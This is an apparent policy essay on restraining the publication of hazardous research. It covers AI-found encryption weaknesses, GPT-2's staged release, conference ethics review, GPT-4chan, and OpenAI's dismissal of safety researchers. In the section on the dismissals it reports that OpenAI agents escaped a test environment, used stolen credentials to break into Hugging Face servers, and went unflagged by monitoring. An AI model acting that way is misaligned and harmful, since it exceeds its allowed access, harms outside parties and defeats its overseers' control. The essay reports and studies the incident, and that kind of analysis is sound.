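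It is unclear who would have prevailed if the companies and the government had disagreed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord. The accord was a set of voluntary commitments from September, and Clayton did not mention a legal order. Because the companies knew the most about the findings, they may have had most of the real authority, even if the government decided when to issue its own warning.

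The government now needed the cooperation of only two companies, both of which could instruct their staff, whereas the NSA's voluntary review had relied on dozens of academics.

The review group has much less influence. It claims no power to stop or require publication, and Otto found nothing on its website about how it chooses cases. It can assess only what laboratories decide to show it. In its statement of 30 November, CIRG urged AI companies to share their findings with cryptographers, including what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent. The companies can ignore this request without penalty. They did not mention the group on 5 December, and its only published assessment is about lattices.

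The companies may, however, have gained some influence over academic cryptographers. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the withheld findings have sworn to keep them secret. If they talked, they would risk losing access to information about the most important event of their careers. The NSA never had this kind of influence over university cryptographers. But if AI models make many of the important discoveries, academics will depend on the companies to learn of them early. The threat of losing access works best against people who speak under their own names. It would not deter an anonymous source like Schneier's, who may not have promised secrecy in the first place.

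### Control of the models as a choke point

The companies could keep their methods secret because very few organizations had models capable of finding the weaknesses. Schrottenloher needed only published papers and an ordinary computer to match Google's circuits. An outsider would apparently need either a comparable model or an insight that human cryptographers had missed for years to repeat the work of Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had not released their models, so nobody could rent them.

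This is centralized control of equipment, combined with control of employment, since the same companies employed the people who knew about the weaknesses. The owner of a model can control its use more finely than the owner of a particle accelerator can, letting customers use it for almost everything while blocking requests for help with code-breaking. Both companies say they are strengthening such safeguards on their commercial and internal models. With these safeguards, they can restrain even researchers who have never agreed to any hazard norm, as long as those researchers depend on their models.

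This control may not last, because two companies found the weaknesses separately. The *New York Times* reportedly dates Anthropic's discovery to October and says that OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. If OpenAI had heard that there was something to find, its success is weaker evidence of how soon a laboratory without that hint would have found it. But every laboratory has had that hint since 2 December.

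The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Code-breaking ability has also spread quickly among AI models. Anthropic says that in the previous year language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. In July researchers released a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, and the five models they tested broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve full-strength ones (The Hacker News, 2026). Those tasks may be much easier than attacking a system that protects the internet. Still, the HAWK attack cost around $100,000, which many research groups could afford, so the main limit is access to a capable model.

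The secret must last until defenders have replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the warning. American and British authorities have set a goal of the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Suppose that one other laboratory has a 5% chance each month of finding the method:

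- Over seven months, the chance that it succeeds is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%.
- With three such laboratories working independently, the chance over seven months is about 66%.
- With only one laboratory but 49 months, the chance is about 92%.

The 5% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why the companies and the government kept information secret while also urging quick action. NIST has said it will soon set earlier dates for retiring vulnerable encryption.

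Replacing a vulnerable encryption system faster will not protect any messages that adversaries have already recorded. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Keeping the weakness secret can only delay the decryption of those copies.

### Confusion and market swings

The NSA wanted work on replacing encryption to speed up immediately, while the joint statement issued the same day played down any immediate threat. Both could be right, since the work takes years and has to start well before an attack becomes practical. But readers could not judge how urgent it was without knowing what the weakness was.

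People with inside knowledge did little to clarify the warning. Prince told people not to ignore it and to assume that it covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack (2026) says in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found unclear. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, waited until late on 3 December to publish a short statement. It named no vulnerable algorithm and, in Soghoian's reading, did not address the withheld findings.

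Outside experts also disagreed. Valsorda drew his conclusion about elliptic curves on 2 December. The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The former NSA official Rob Joyce also thought people were reading too much into the advisories. All of them were experienced, but most were interpreting a few pages of official prose because they had no paper to check.

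Investors reacted as well. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bitcoin was at a two-year low on 3 December. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. On Saturday a US official told Axios that "People don't need to hoard food". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes that day's statements from the companies and the government as an effort to avoid a repeat of the chaotic warnings.

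Secrecy was probably responsible for only part of the fall in Bitcoin's price. A full paper showing a weakness in Bitcoin's cryptography would also have lowered the price, perhaps by more, but it would have let specialists tell investors how serious the weakness was.

Soghoian worries most about the expense and disruption of a rushed replacement. He compares it to the upgrades companies made before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. He warns that hurried changes can take important systems offline. Engineers who don't know which systems are most exposed may also start with the wrong ones.

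### Arguments over withholding

The main argument for withholding is that defenders need time. No single vendor can fix a weakness in the mathematics, and anyone who learned the method in the meantime might be able to use it. The companies say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but that is true only if attackers don't find them too.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, supports this kind of caution but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes responsible disclosure as essential when people need time to assess a discovery and respond. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Her argument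 weighs against the Trump administration's request that AI companies pause research on breaking encryption. A pause might still gain some time if the American companies are well ahead, but it would also delay their discovery of other flaws that need fixing.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement. Both companies have an obvious interest in continuing their research, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but neither fact makes her argument wrong. However, she also credits the strength of modern cryptography in her essay largely to decades of open inquiry and independent peer review, and outside researchers cannot review the method while it is withheld. Like Google, the companies have given no date for publishing it, so organizations that delay replacing their encryption face an unknown risk but no deadline.

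Soghoian also objects that the public cannot tell whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, and kept them secret to exploit them, it deprived everyone of years in which they could have replaced their encryption without rushing. He offers no evidence that the NSA knew, and says that only people with access to classified information could tell. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is some evidence that it didn't, though an allied agency might not know about an earlier discovery or might not disclose it. The NSA's call for rapid replacement is also hard to reconcile with wanting to keep exploiting the weaknesses. More generally, Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions.

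Knodel, who wrote before the companies' joint statement, thinks commentators should have waited for the facts. That was good advice about the lattice papers, since anyone who waited until 30 November got the results and an expert assessment. It is less helpful to an engineer who has to replace encryption now and doesn't know when the details will be released.

Nobody outside the small group with access can yet tell whether the withholding has protected anyone. As of 7 December there was no public report of an attack using the weaknesses, but only five days had passed since the warning. Google learned that its secret was out because Schrottenloher published his circuits under his own name. A spy agency that rediscovered this method would have good reason to keep quiet, so the secrecy could fail long before the companies found out.

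## Machine learning: staged release, ethics review and public condemnation

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their attacks on encryption secret because they owned the models that found them and employed the researchers involved. Machine learning has few such controls outside the frontier labs. Researchers post papers on preprint servers that do not screen for hazards, and put code and trained models on hosting sites used in many countries. They can also choose among several large conferences. NeurIPS alone received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Another conference, ICLR, puts all submissions online after making its decisions, including those it rejects, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026).

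Machine learning researchers have still tried to restrain one another, first by setting an example, then by adding ethics review to conferences, and once by publicly condemning a colleague.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text coherently for a page or more. The company worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It published a small version of the model and a paper on the method, but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code.

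OpenAI knew that some other groups could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, the company revised its position and began a staged release, publishing versions with successively more parameters (the values a model learns in training).

| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | What other developers did |
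|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some began trying to reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Two teams with similar models withheld their largest versions |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2, and one soon released a full-size copy |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Some had already released larger models |

OpenAI let outside partners study the larger versions of GPT-2 before it released them. Cornell University researchers found that people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the August version. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse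 so far".

VentureBeat reported critics' complaints that outsiders could not fully verify OpenAI's results. EFF, the civil liberties group that had backed Bernstein's lawsuit, thought OpenAI should have handled the release better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. It also warned against hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. The partners' studies later supplied some of that evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research can make lasting progress only if researchers consider how people might misuse their models.

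Several developers followed OpenAI's example, although nobody could have punished them for refusing. OpenAI reported in August that no one had yet released a full-size copy. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had held back a large version of its own, as had the University of Washington and Allen Institute team that built Grover, a similar model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his copy on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He then decided against it, explaining in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might save someone much of the computing needed to build a better one.

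Soon after OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, published a full-size copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and argued that withholding the model achieved little because so many people could replicate it. It also argued that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

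The number of capable groups made this outcome likely. If six groups could each release a copy independently, each would have to hold back with a probability of about 89% to keep the chance of any release below half. The copy did no known harm, so the people who acted alone may have judged the risk better than the people who waited.

Leahy and the Brown students had both used computing time from the same Google programme. Google could have delayed both projects by refusing, so the field had something of a choke point in 2019, though OpenAI did not control it. Falling costs have since removed it for models of this size. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, said he could train a model to match GPT-2 in about three hours for $73. The original cost roughly $43,000 to train.

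OpenAI had trouble discussing unreleased models with other groups because it often didn't know whom to contact. In June 2019 it began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. They wanted to draw up questions for scientists to ask before publishing and frameworks for deciding whether to publish. This could help researchers who wanted advice, but the Partnership controlled nothing that the Brown students needed.

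### What researchers said they wanted

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another large conference. The survey went by email to 3,030 people in September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full model, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, although only 20% agreed strongly. The survey described such review as serious, informed discussion of the ethics of publishing, so respondents could agree with it without accepting that a reviewer could forbid publication.

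Among respondents asked about each item, 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. OpenAI acted in line with these views when it published GPT-2's method but delayed releasing the model. A norm against publishing a dangerous method would probably meet much more resistance, even though a capable developer may need only the method to build the model.

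The survey also suggests who could run a review that researchers would accept. Respondents rated scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations above 2 on a trust scale from 0 to 3, while those working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. Cryptographers had been similarly suspicious of the NSA, and an association of universities had to broker their agreement.

Researchers objected most strongly to weapons. Some 58% strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization took it up. They might not have followed through, but employees had already shown they could influence an employer. In 2018 about 3,000 Google staff signed a petition against a Pentagon project, and Google let the contract lapse. Where skilled staff are scarce, they can sometimes enforce a norm against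 the company that employs them.

These answers are seven years old and predate the chatbots that made language models familiar to the public. Academics were also more likely to respond than industry researchers.

### Ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the possible benefits and harms of their work. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes the new rules, under which the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was. If reviewers flagged a paper that had strong technical reviews, it went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. The blog Computational Complexity (2021) reported that thirteen papers reached this stage. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes.

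The next year NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist and sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, whatever its technical merits. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the organizers wanted to educate authors and "not to police submissions". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that their authors make changes, which all eight teams did, and rejected one because its authors could not have fixed the problems in time. Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021) reported in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* that NAACL, a conference on language processing, sent about 150 papers to ethics review the same year and rejected one.

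The small number of rejections is weak evidence that few papers were dangerous, because the 2021 figures show that the process could not reliably find the ones that were. As an experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. The committees flagged 23 papers in one set of reviews and 22 in the other, but only three papers were flagged in both. If all these flags were justified, a committee had only about a 13% chance of catching a paper that deserved one. To satisfy the condition *d* × *S* > *G*, a sanction would then have to harm an author more than seven times as much as publishing benefited them, and rejection by one conference does far less harm than that.

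The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. When two of them read the same paper, both found no ethical issue about 35% of the time, and they disagreed about 26% of the time. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the authors presented their results badly.

Most of the concerns were not about hazardous information. In 2023, reviewers flagged 395 papers in the main part of the conference. NeurIPS (2023) counted 122 with concerns about bias and discrimination, 91 about privacy and security, and 76 about inappropriate uses or impacts. But ethics reviewers do sometimes find breaches of a hazard norm. In 2021, they found that some authors had described attacks on systems in use without first giving the operators the proper warning that coordinated disclosure requires.

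The current rules are stricter, at least as written. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also tells authors who release models with a high risk of misuse to include safeguards, such as a code of conduct for users. But it requires authors to provide enough information to reproduce their results, and encourages them to share code and model weights. Like the molecular biology journals that demanded gene sequences, the conference has a well-established rule favouring openness and a newer, vaguer one favouring restraint.

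Ethics reviewers can only advise, and the ordinary review committee decides which papers to accept. NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the code, but the conference says this is rare and that it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

Most of the authors whom Nishi and colleagues studied did not act on reviewers' ethics advice. ICLR reviewers flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, a rise probably due partly to the growth of AI conferences. The team found later versions of 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. In 217 of them, the authors had changed nothing relevant to the ethical concern, and in another 153 they had changed mainly the wording. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests or restrictions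 on access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. One author they interviewed compared peer review to a "coin flip". The study probably understates the influence of ethics review, because it misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag and because some flags deserved no response. But the pattern is consistent with a sanction that lasts only until the author submits the paper elsewhere.

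### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model he called GPT-4chan. He had further trained an existing open-weight model on posts from a message board full of racist and other hateful content. Bots running the model then posed as humans and wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board within a few days. According to The Gradient (2022), Kilcher put the trained model on Hugging Face for anyone to download and published code for running it, but did not release the code for the bots.

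Hugging Face at first left the model up but disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the site. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that Kilcher had clearly warned people about the model and that researchers could learn from it, according to the AI Incident Database. After more criticism, the company hurriedly built a way to limit access, then blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and one of its staff later said the company probably should have asked him to wait.

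On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's use of the bots as "a clear example of irresponsible practice". By 5 July 360 people had signed it, including prominent professors and researchers at Google, Meta, DeepMind and OpenAI. The statement accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as detecting it, and acknowledged that the field had no agreed norms for releasing such models. The signatories were therefore trying to establish a norm by publicly condemning Kilcher.

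Kilcher called the project a prank and asked his critics for a concrete example of harm. He also told Fortune (2022) that the project had prompted a discussion about how AI systems interact with people online. The Gradient's writer answered that the absence of proven harm within days of a release means little, and that Kilcher could have given the model only to researchers who asked for it. Dustin Tran, a Google researcher, also opposed the unrestricted release, but in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* he objects that a condemnation letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

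The condemnation seems to have done Kilcher little harm. His video had 143,000 views when The Gradient's article appeared, making it his fifth most watched, though he earned no advertising money from it. His Hugging Face profile still lists the model, along with a research paper from 2023 and his membership of several AI projects. Kilcher had his own audience, much of which approved of what he had done. The signatories' disapproval might have mattered more to a student who needed a reference from one of them.

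Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the AI safety researcher who first drew attention to the model, may have suffered more. She received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. The dispute also made the model easier to find, so criticizing it in public created an attention hazard.

### Penalties for other offences

Conferences do enforce other rules. NeurIPS can reject a paper unread for breaking its formatting rules. If it catches authors and reviewers colluding, it rejects all their papers under consideration, and it can give their names to other conferences and inform their employers. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that ICLR has said it will reject papers without review if it has "concrete evidence" that the authors used AI without permission or disclosure.

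In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, announced that it would reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for breaking its rules on AI writing (NeurIPS, 2026). Another 123 submissions risked rejection unless their authors provided evidence of substantial human work. By comparison, in 2020 and 2021 the main conference rejected five papers out of more than 18,000 on ethical grounds.

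Conferences evidently act despite doubt about individual cases, since NeurIPS relied in 2026 on a detection model that it had to check for false positives. NeurIPS also has formal powers to enforce its ethics code, as its handbook allows much the same penalties for violating the code as for collusion, including revoking a paper's publication.

Self-interest probably explains part of the difference. AI-written papers waste reviewers' time and damage the conference's reputation, so the organizers benefit directly from rejecting them. If someone misuses a published method, the victims are usually strangers, so the conference gains little by rejecting the paper. Rejection also works better against misconduct than against dangerous methods. An author who submits a machine-written paper wants credit, which the conference can withhold. But if a dangerous method is already on a preprint server, rejecting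 the paper punishes the author without removing the danger.

Nishi and colleagues suggest two reforms to help with these problems. Authors would confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and an independent ethics reviewer would reassess them. Conferences would also require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors could still change the experiment. Conferences already share the names of people who collude, so they have some experience coordinating. But neither reform would affect a developer who releases a model without submitting a paper.

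### Open-weight models

Companies now release far more capable models this way. A developer who wants to limit misuse has to act before release, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data.

A change made during training applies to every copy of a model, whereas Hugging Face's block on GPT-4chan affected only the copy on its own site. But the developer has to choose to make the change, and a competitor can release a model without it. The change may also make the model less useful to people who defend computer systems.

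Someone with enough data and computing power could also try to train the missing skills back in. Kilcher made GPT-4chan by retraining a public model, and the Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2. A company that offers a model only through its own website can block such users or withdraw the model, but neither a developer nor a hosting site can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

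## AI safety research: who can restrict publication today

Some of what AI safety researchers learn can also help people build or misuse AI systems. These researchers post their work in the same places as other machine learning researchers, where nobody screens it for hazards. But many of them work for a handful of companies or need those companies' permission to study the most capable models, so an employer or a model's owner can restrict their research far more effectively than a conference can.

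### Which results the field considers hazardous

The hazard specific to this field is that research can make AI more capable. Someone who studies how a network learns may discover how to train it faster, and many safety researchers think AI is already advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. Research can also reveal dangerous abilities. When a test shows that a model can help with cyberattacks, its developer learns of the risk, but attackers also learn which model to use. Work on safeguards can be hazardous too, because a precise account of how a monitor fails helps people evade it as well as repair it.

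Results that speed up AI development are the hardest to restrict by agreement, because most machine learning researchers would call a faster training method progress. Any harm would be spread widely and might come years later, so a critic could not point to a victim or a particular attack. Weaknesses in safeguards are easier to handle, since developers can usually change them and researchers can use coordinated disclosure, an existing practice in software security.

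### Who controls what researchers need

The field is small. Stephen McAleese, who tracks its growth, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and related work. The main employers are the frontier labs, a few dozen nonprofits, some universities, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

People move between these employers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, reports that before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK institute, and Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In such a small field, a researcher's next employer has probably heard about any breach at the last one. Yannic Kilcher, by contrast, could disregard 360 signatures because his audience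 was outside the profession.

Safety research outside the labs has few funders. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic one. Early that year it invited proposals for about $40 million in technical safety grants. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A nonprofit might have to close if it lost the largest funder's support, but lab employees don't need grants, and neither do people who work on theory or run small experiments on open-weight models.

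Access to unreleased models is the most centralized point of control, because only the company that trained a model can grant it. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished version shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Labs can also bring in outsiders on their own terms. In April 2026, OpenAI launched a fellowship for external researchers to do independent safety work at the company, The Next Web reports.

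No single body controls where AI safety research is published. The labs run their own research sites, and everyone else can use the preprint server arXiv or online forums. The Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers discuss their work, limits who may post, but its larger sister site LessWrong accepts newcomers. Governments have mostly made requests so far, including one in December 2026 that AI companies pause research on breaking encryption.

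### Written policies

In November 2018, Nate Soares, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced an unusually strict publication policy. Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. One reason he gave was that researchers could think more freely without worrying whether each idea was safe to share. In 2020 MIRI said that the research begun under this policy had largely failed. Because most of it was unpublished, other researchers had little chance to learn from the failure.

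Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much more detailed. Conjecture was a new AI company in London, run by Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to release his copy of GPT-2. Its rules for staff cover only information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI. Even letting outsiders learn of an interest in a published training technique counts as hazardous, because it would draw attention to the technique, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

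The policy sorts information into secret (for named individuals), private (for named groups, such as one other laboratory) and public. A project goes through these steps:

1. The project's leader and a coordinator, Leahy, choose a level at the start. Anyone may ask for secrecy, and the coordinator has to justify refusing.
2. An access document lists everyone who knows about the project and anything they may tell others.
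3. To add someone to a secret project, a member consults the leader and then the rest of the team. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto even a unanimous choice.
4. Moving a project from secret to private requires the consent of every member and the coordinator.
5. Publishing a private project requires the consent of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom Conjecture was still recruiting when it posted the policy.

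Short lists of names reduce the risk of leaks. Conjecture calculates that if each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is only 21%. For a project with five members, it would be 77%. But the rule on publishing gives every member a veto, which creates the opposite risk, that harmless results are withheld. If each of six members independently and wrongly objected to 10% of harmless results, they would block about 47% of them before any outsider saw them.

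Conjecture promised to dismiss anyone who intentionally broke the policy, including senior leaders, and to be lenient about mistakes. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, but everyone who knew the secret could see how he decided. If he was the suspect, a deputy would judge the case, perhaps with outside help. Other organizations that shared secrets with Conjecture risked only their reputations. The company thought this was enough "at current scale" because the field was small, which implies that the sanction will weaken as the field grows.

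The frontier labs have published less about their procedures. Anthropic has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and has a formal review for difficult cases. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind required a six-month wait before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic.

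The delay at Google DeepMind was reportedly meant to protect its competitive position. A company can use the same review to stop a hazardous paper, a commercially valuable one or an embarrassing one, and outsiders see only that no paper appeared. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a similar dispute over economics research. After the economist Tom Cunningham left, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes, because it was building the technology being studied. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work.

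Any of these organizations could presumably fire an employee who published a result without permission. The labs also pay and promote people for unpublished work, so their staff have less to gain from publishing. But if an independent researcher posted the same result, MIRI or Conjecture could only criticize, and a lab could at most close the researcher's account.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers shows what an employer can do. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead a programme that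 set out the company's evidence that its models were safe.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had found a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that after the researchers published their letter on 8 October, OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no details of the violations.

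The researchers gave different accounts of their firings. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident when it spoke to Forlini.

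Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues explain that she was given access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and could not remove it herself. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so humans or software could monitor it. According to the letter, he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

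All three also denied leaking information for a press article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which had raised concerns that such models would be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree mainly over whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI refers to clear policies. The researchers reply that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that the company was writing its policies as it went along, and that they followed the norms of the time. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule on confidentiality and still leave staff unsure how it applies to an outside investigator it invited in. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups.

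The sanction was fast and severe. Korbak says he was called into a meeting with the head of safety, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. NIH took about two years to finish punishing Martin Cline, but its investigators wrote a report that other committees could read. OpenAI both investigated and decided the case, and published neither its evidence nor the rules it had applied. It may have had good reasons for not publishing them, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. The researchers' account is just as hard to check, and they have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably.

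It is also unclear whether the case involved a hazard norm. "Sensitive information" could mean a way to defeat a safeguard, but it could equally mean a trade secret or an executive's correspondence. A company can dismiss people for disclosing any of these, and OpenAI has not indicated which it was. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the sanction protected the public, protected the company or punished people for cooperating with an investigator.

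The dismissals may have affected more people than the three who lost their jobs. Korbak and colleagues fear that people they used to work with are now afraid to raise concerns, because conduct that seemed normal a month earlier might get them fired. Wang warned that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups could be next. The evidence for this fear comes mainly from the people OpenAI fired, and frightened employees seldom give interviews. OpenAI staff had not been especially timid before; according to the letter, 394 of them had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than deciding alone what to tell METR.

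If the fear is real, it also weakens enforcement of hazard norms. Colleagues are often the first to hear about a breach, as they were with Cline and He Jiankui. An employer that makes its staff afraid to talk to outsiders may prevent some leaks, but it may also deter them from reporting its own dangerous mistakes.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Outsiders have good reason to want their own evidence. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI argues that the labs' published tests may not reflect how they use their models internally. OpenAI acknowledged intentionally leaving safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing.

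On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company also published principles for such work, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, six weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations that would work inside the company.

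Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit, have six weeks to assess how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace, but no other compensation.

| Question | Terms for Transluce |
|---|---|
| Who does the work? | Transluce chooses its staff, but OpenAI must approve them |
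| What can they see? | A few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Who controls the report? | Transluce, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of non-public information |
| What can they never publish? | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What can they say about the limits? | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
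| Who sees everything? | The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee |

Some of these terms resemble managed access, since the committee receives findings that the public does not. But the ban on publishing anything about internal models applies to harmless results as well as hazardous ones. It also covers models that may pose risks before release. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an internal test.

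Apollo's agreement gives six people four months inside OpenAI. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This right makes it harder for OpenAI to hide bad news. It also lets readers know that OpenAI is withholding something, though usually without enough detail for anyone to misuse.

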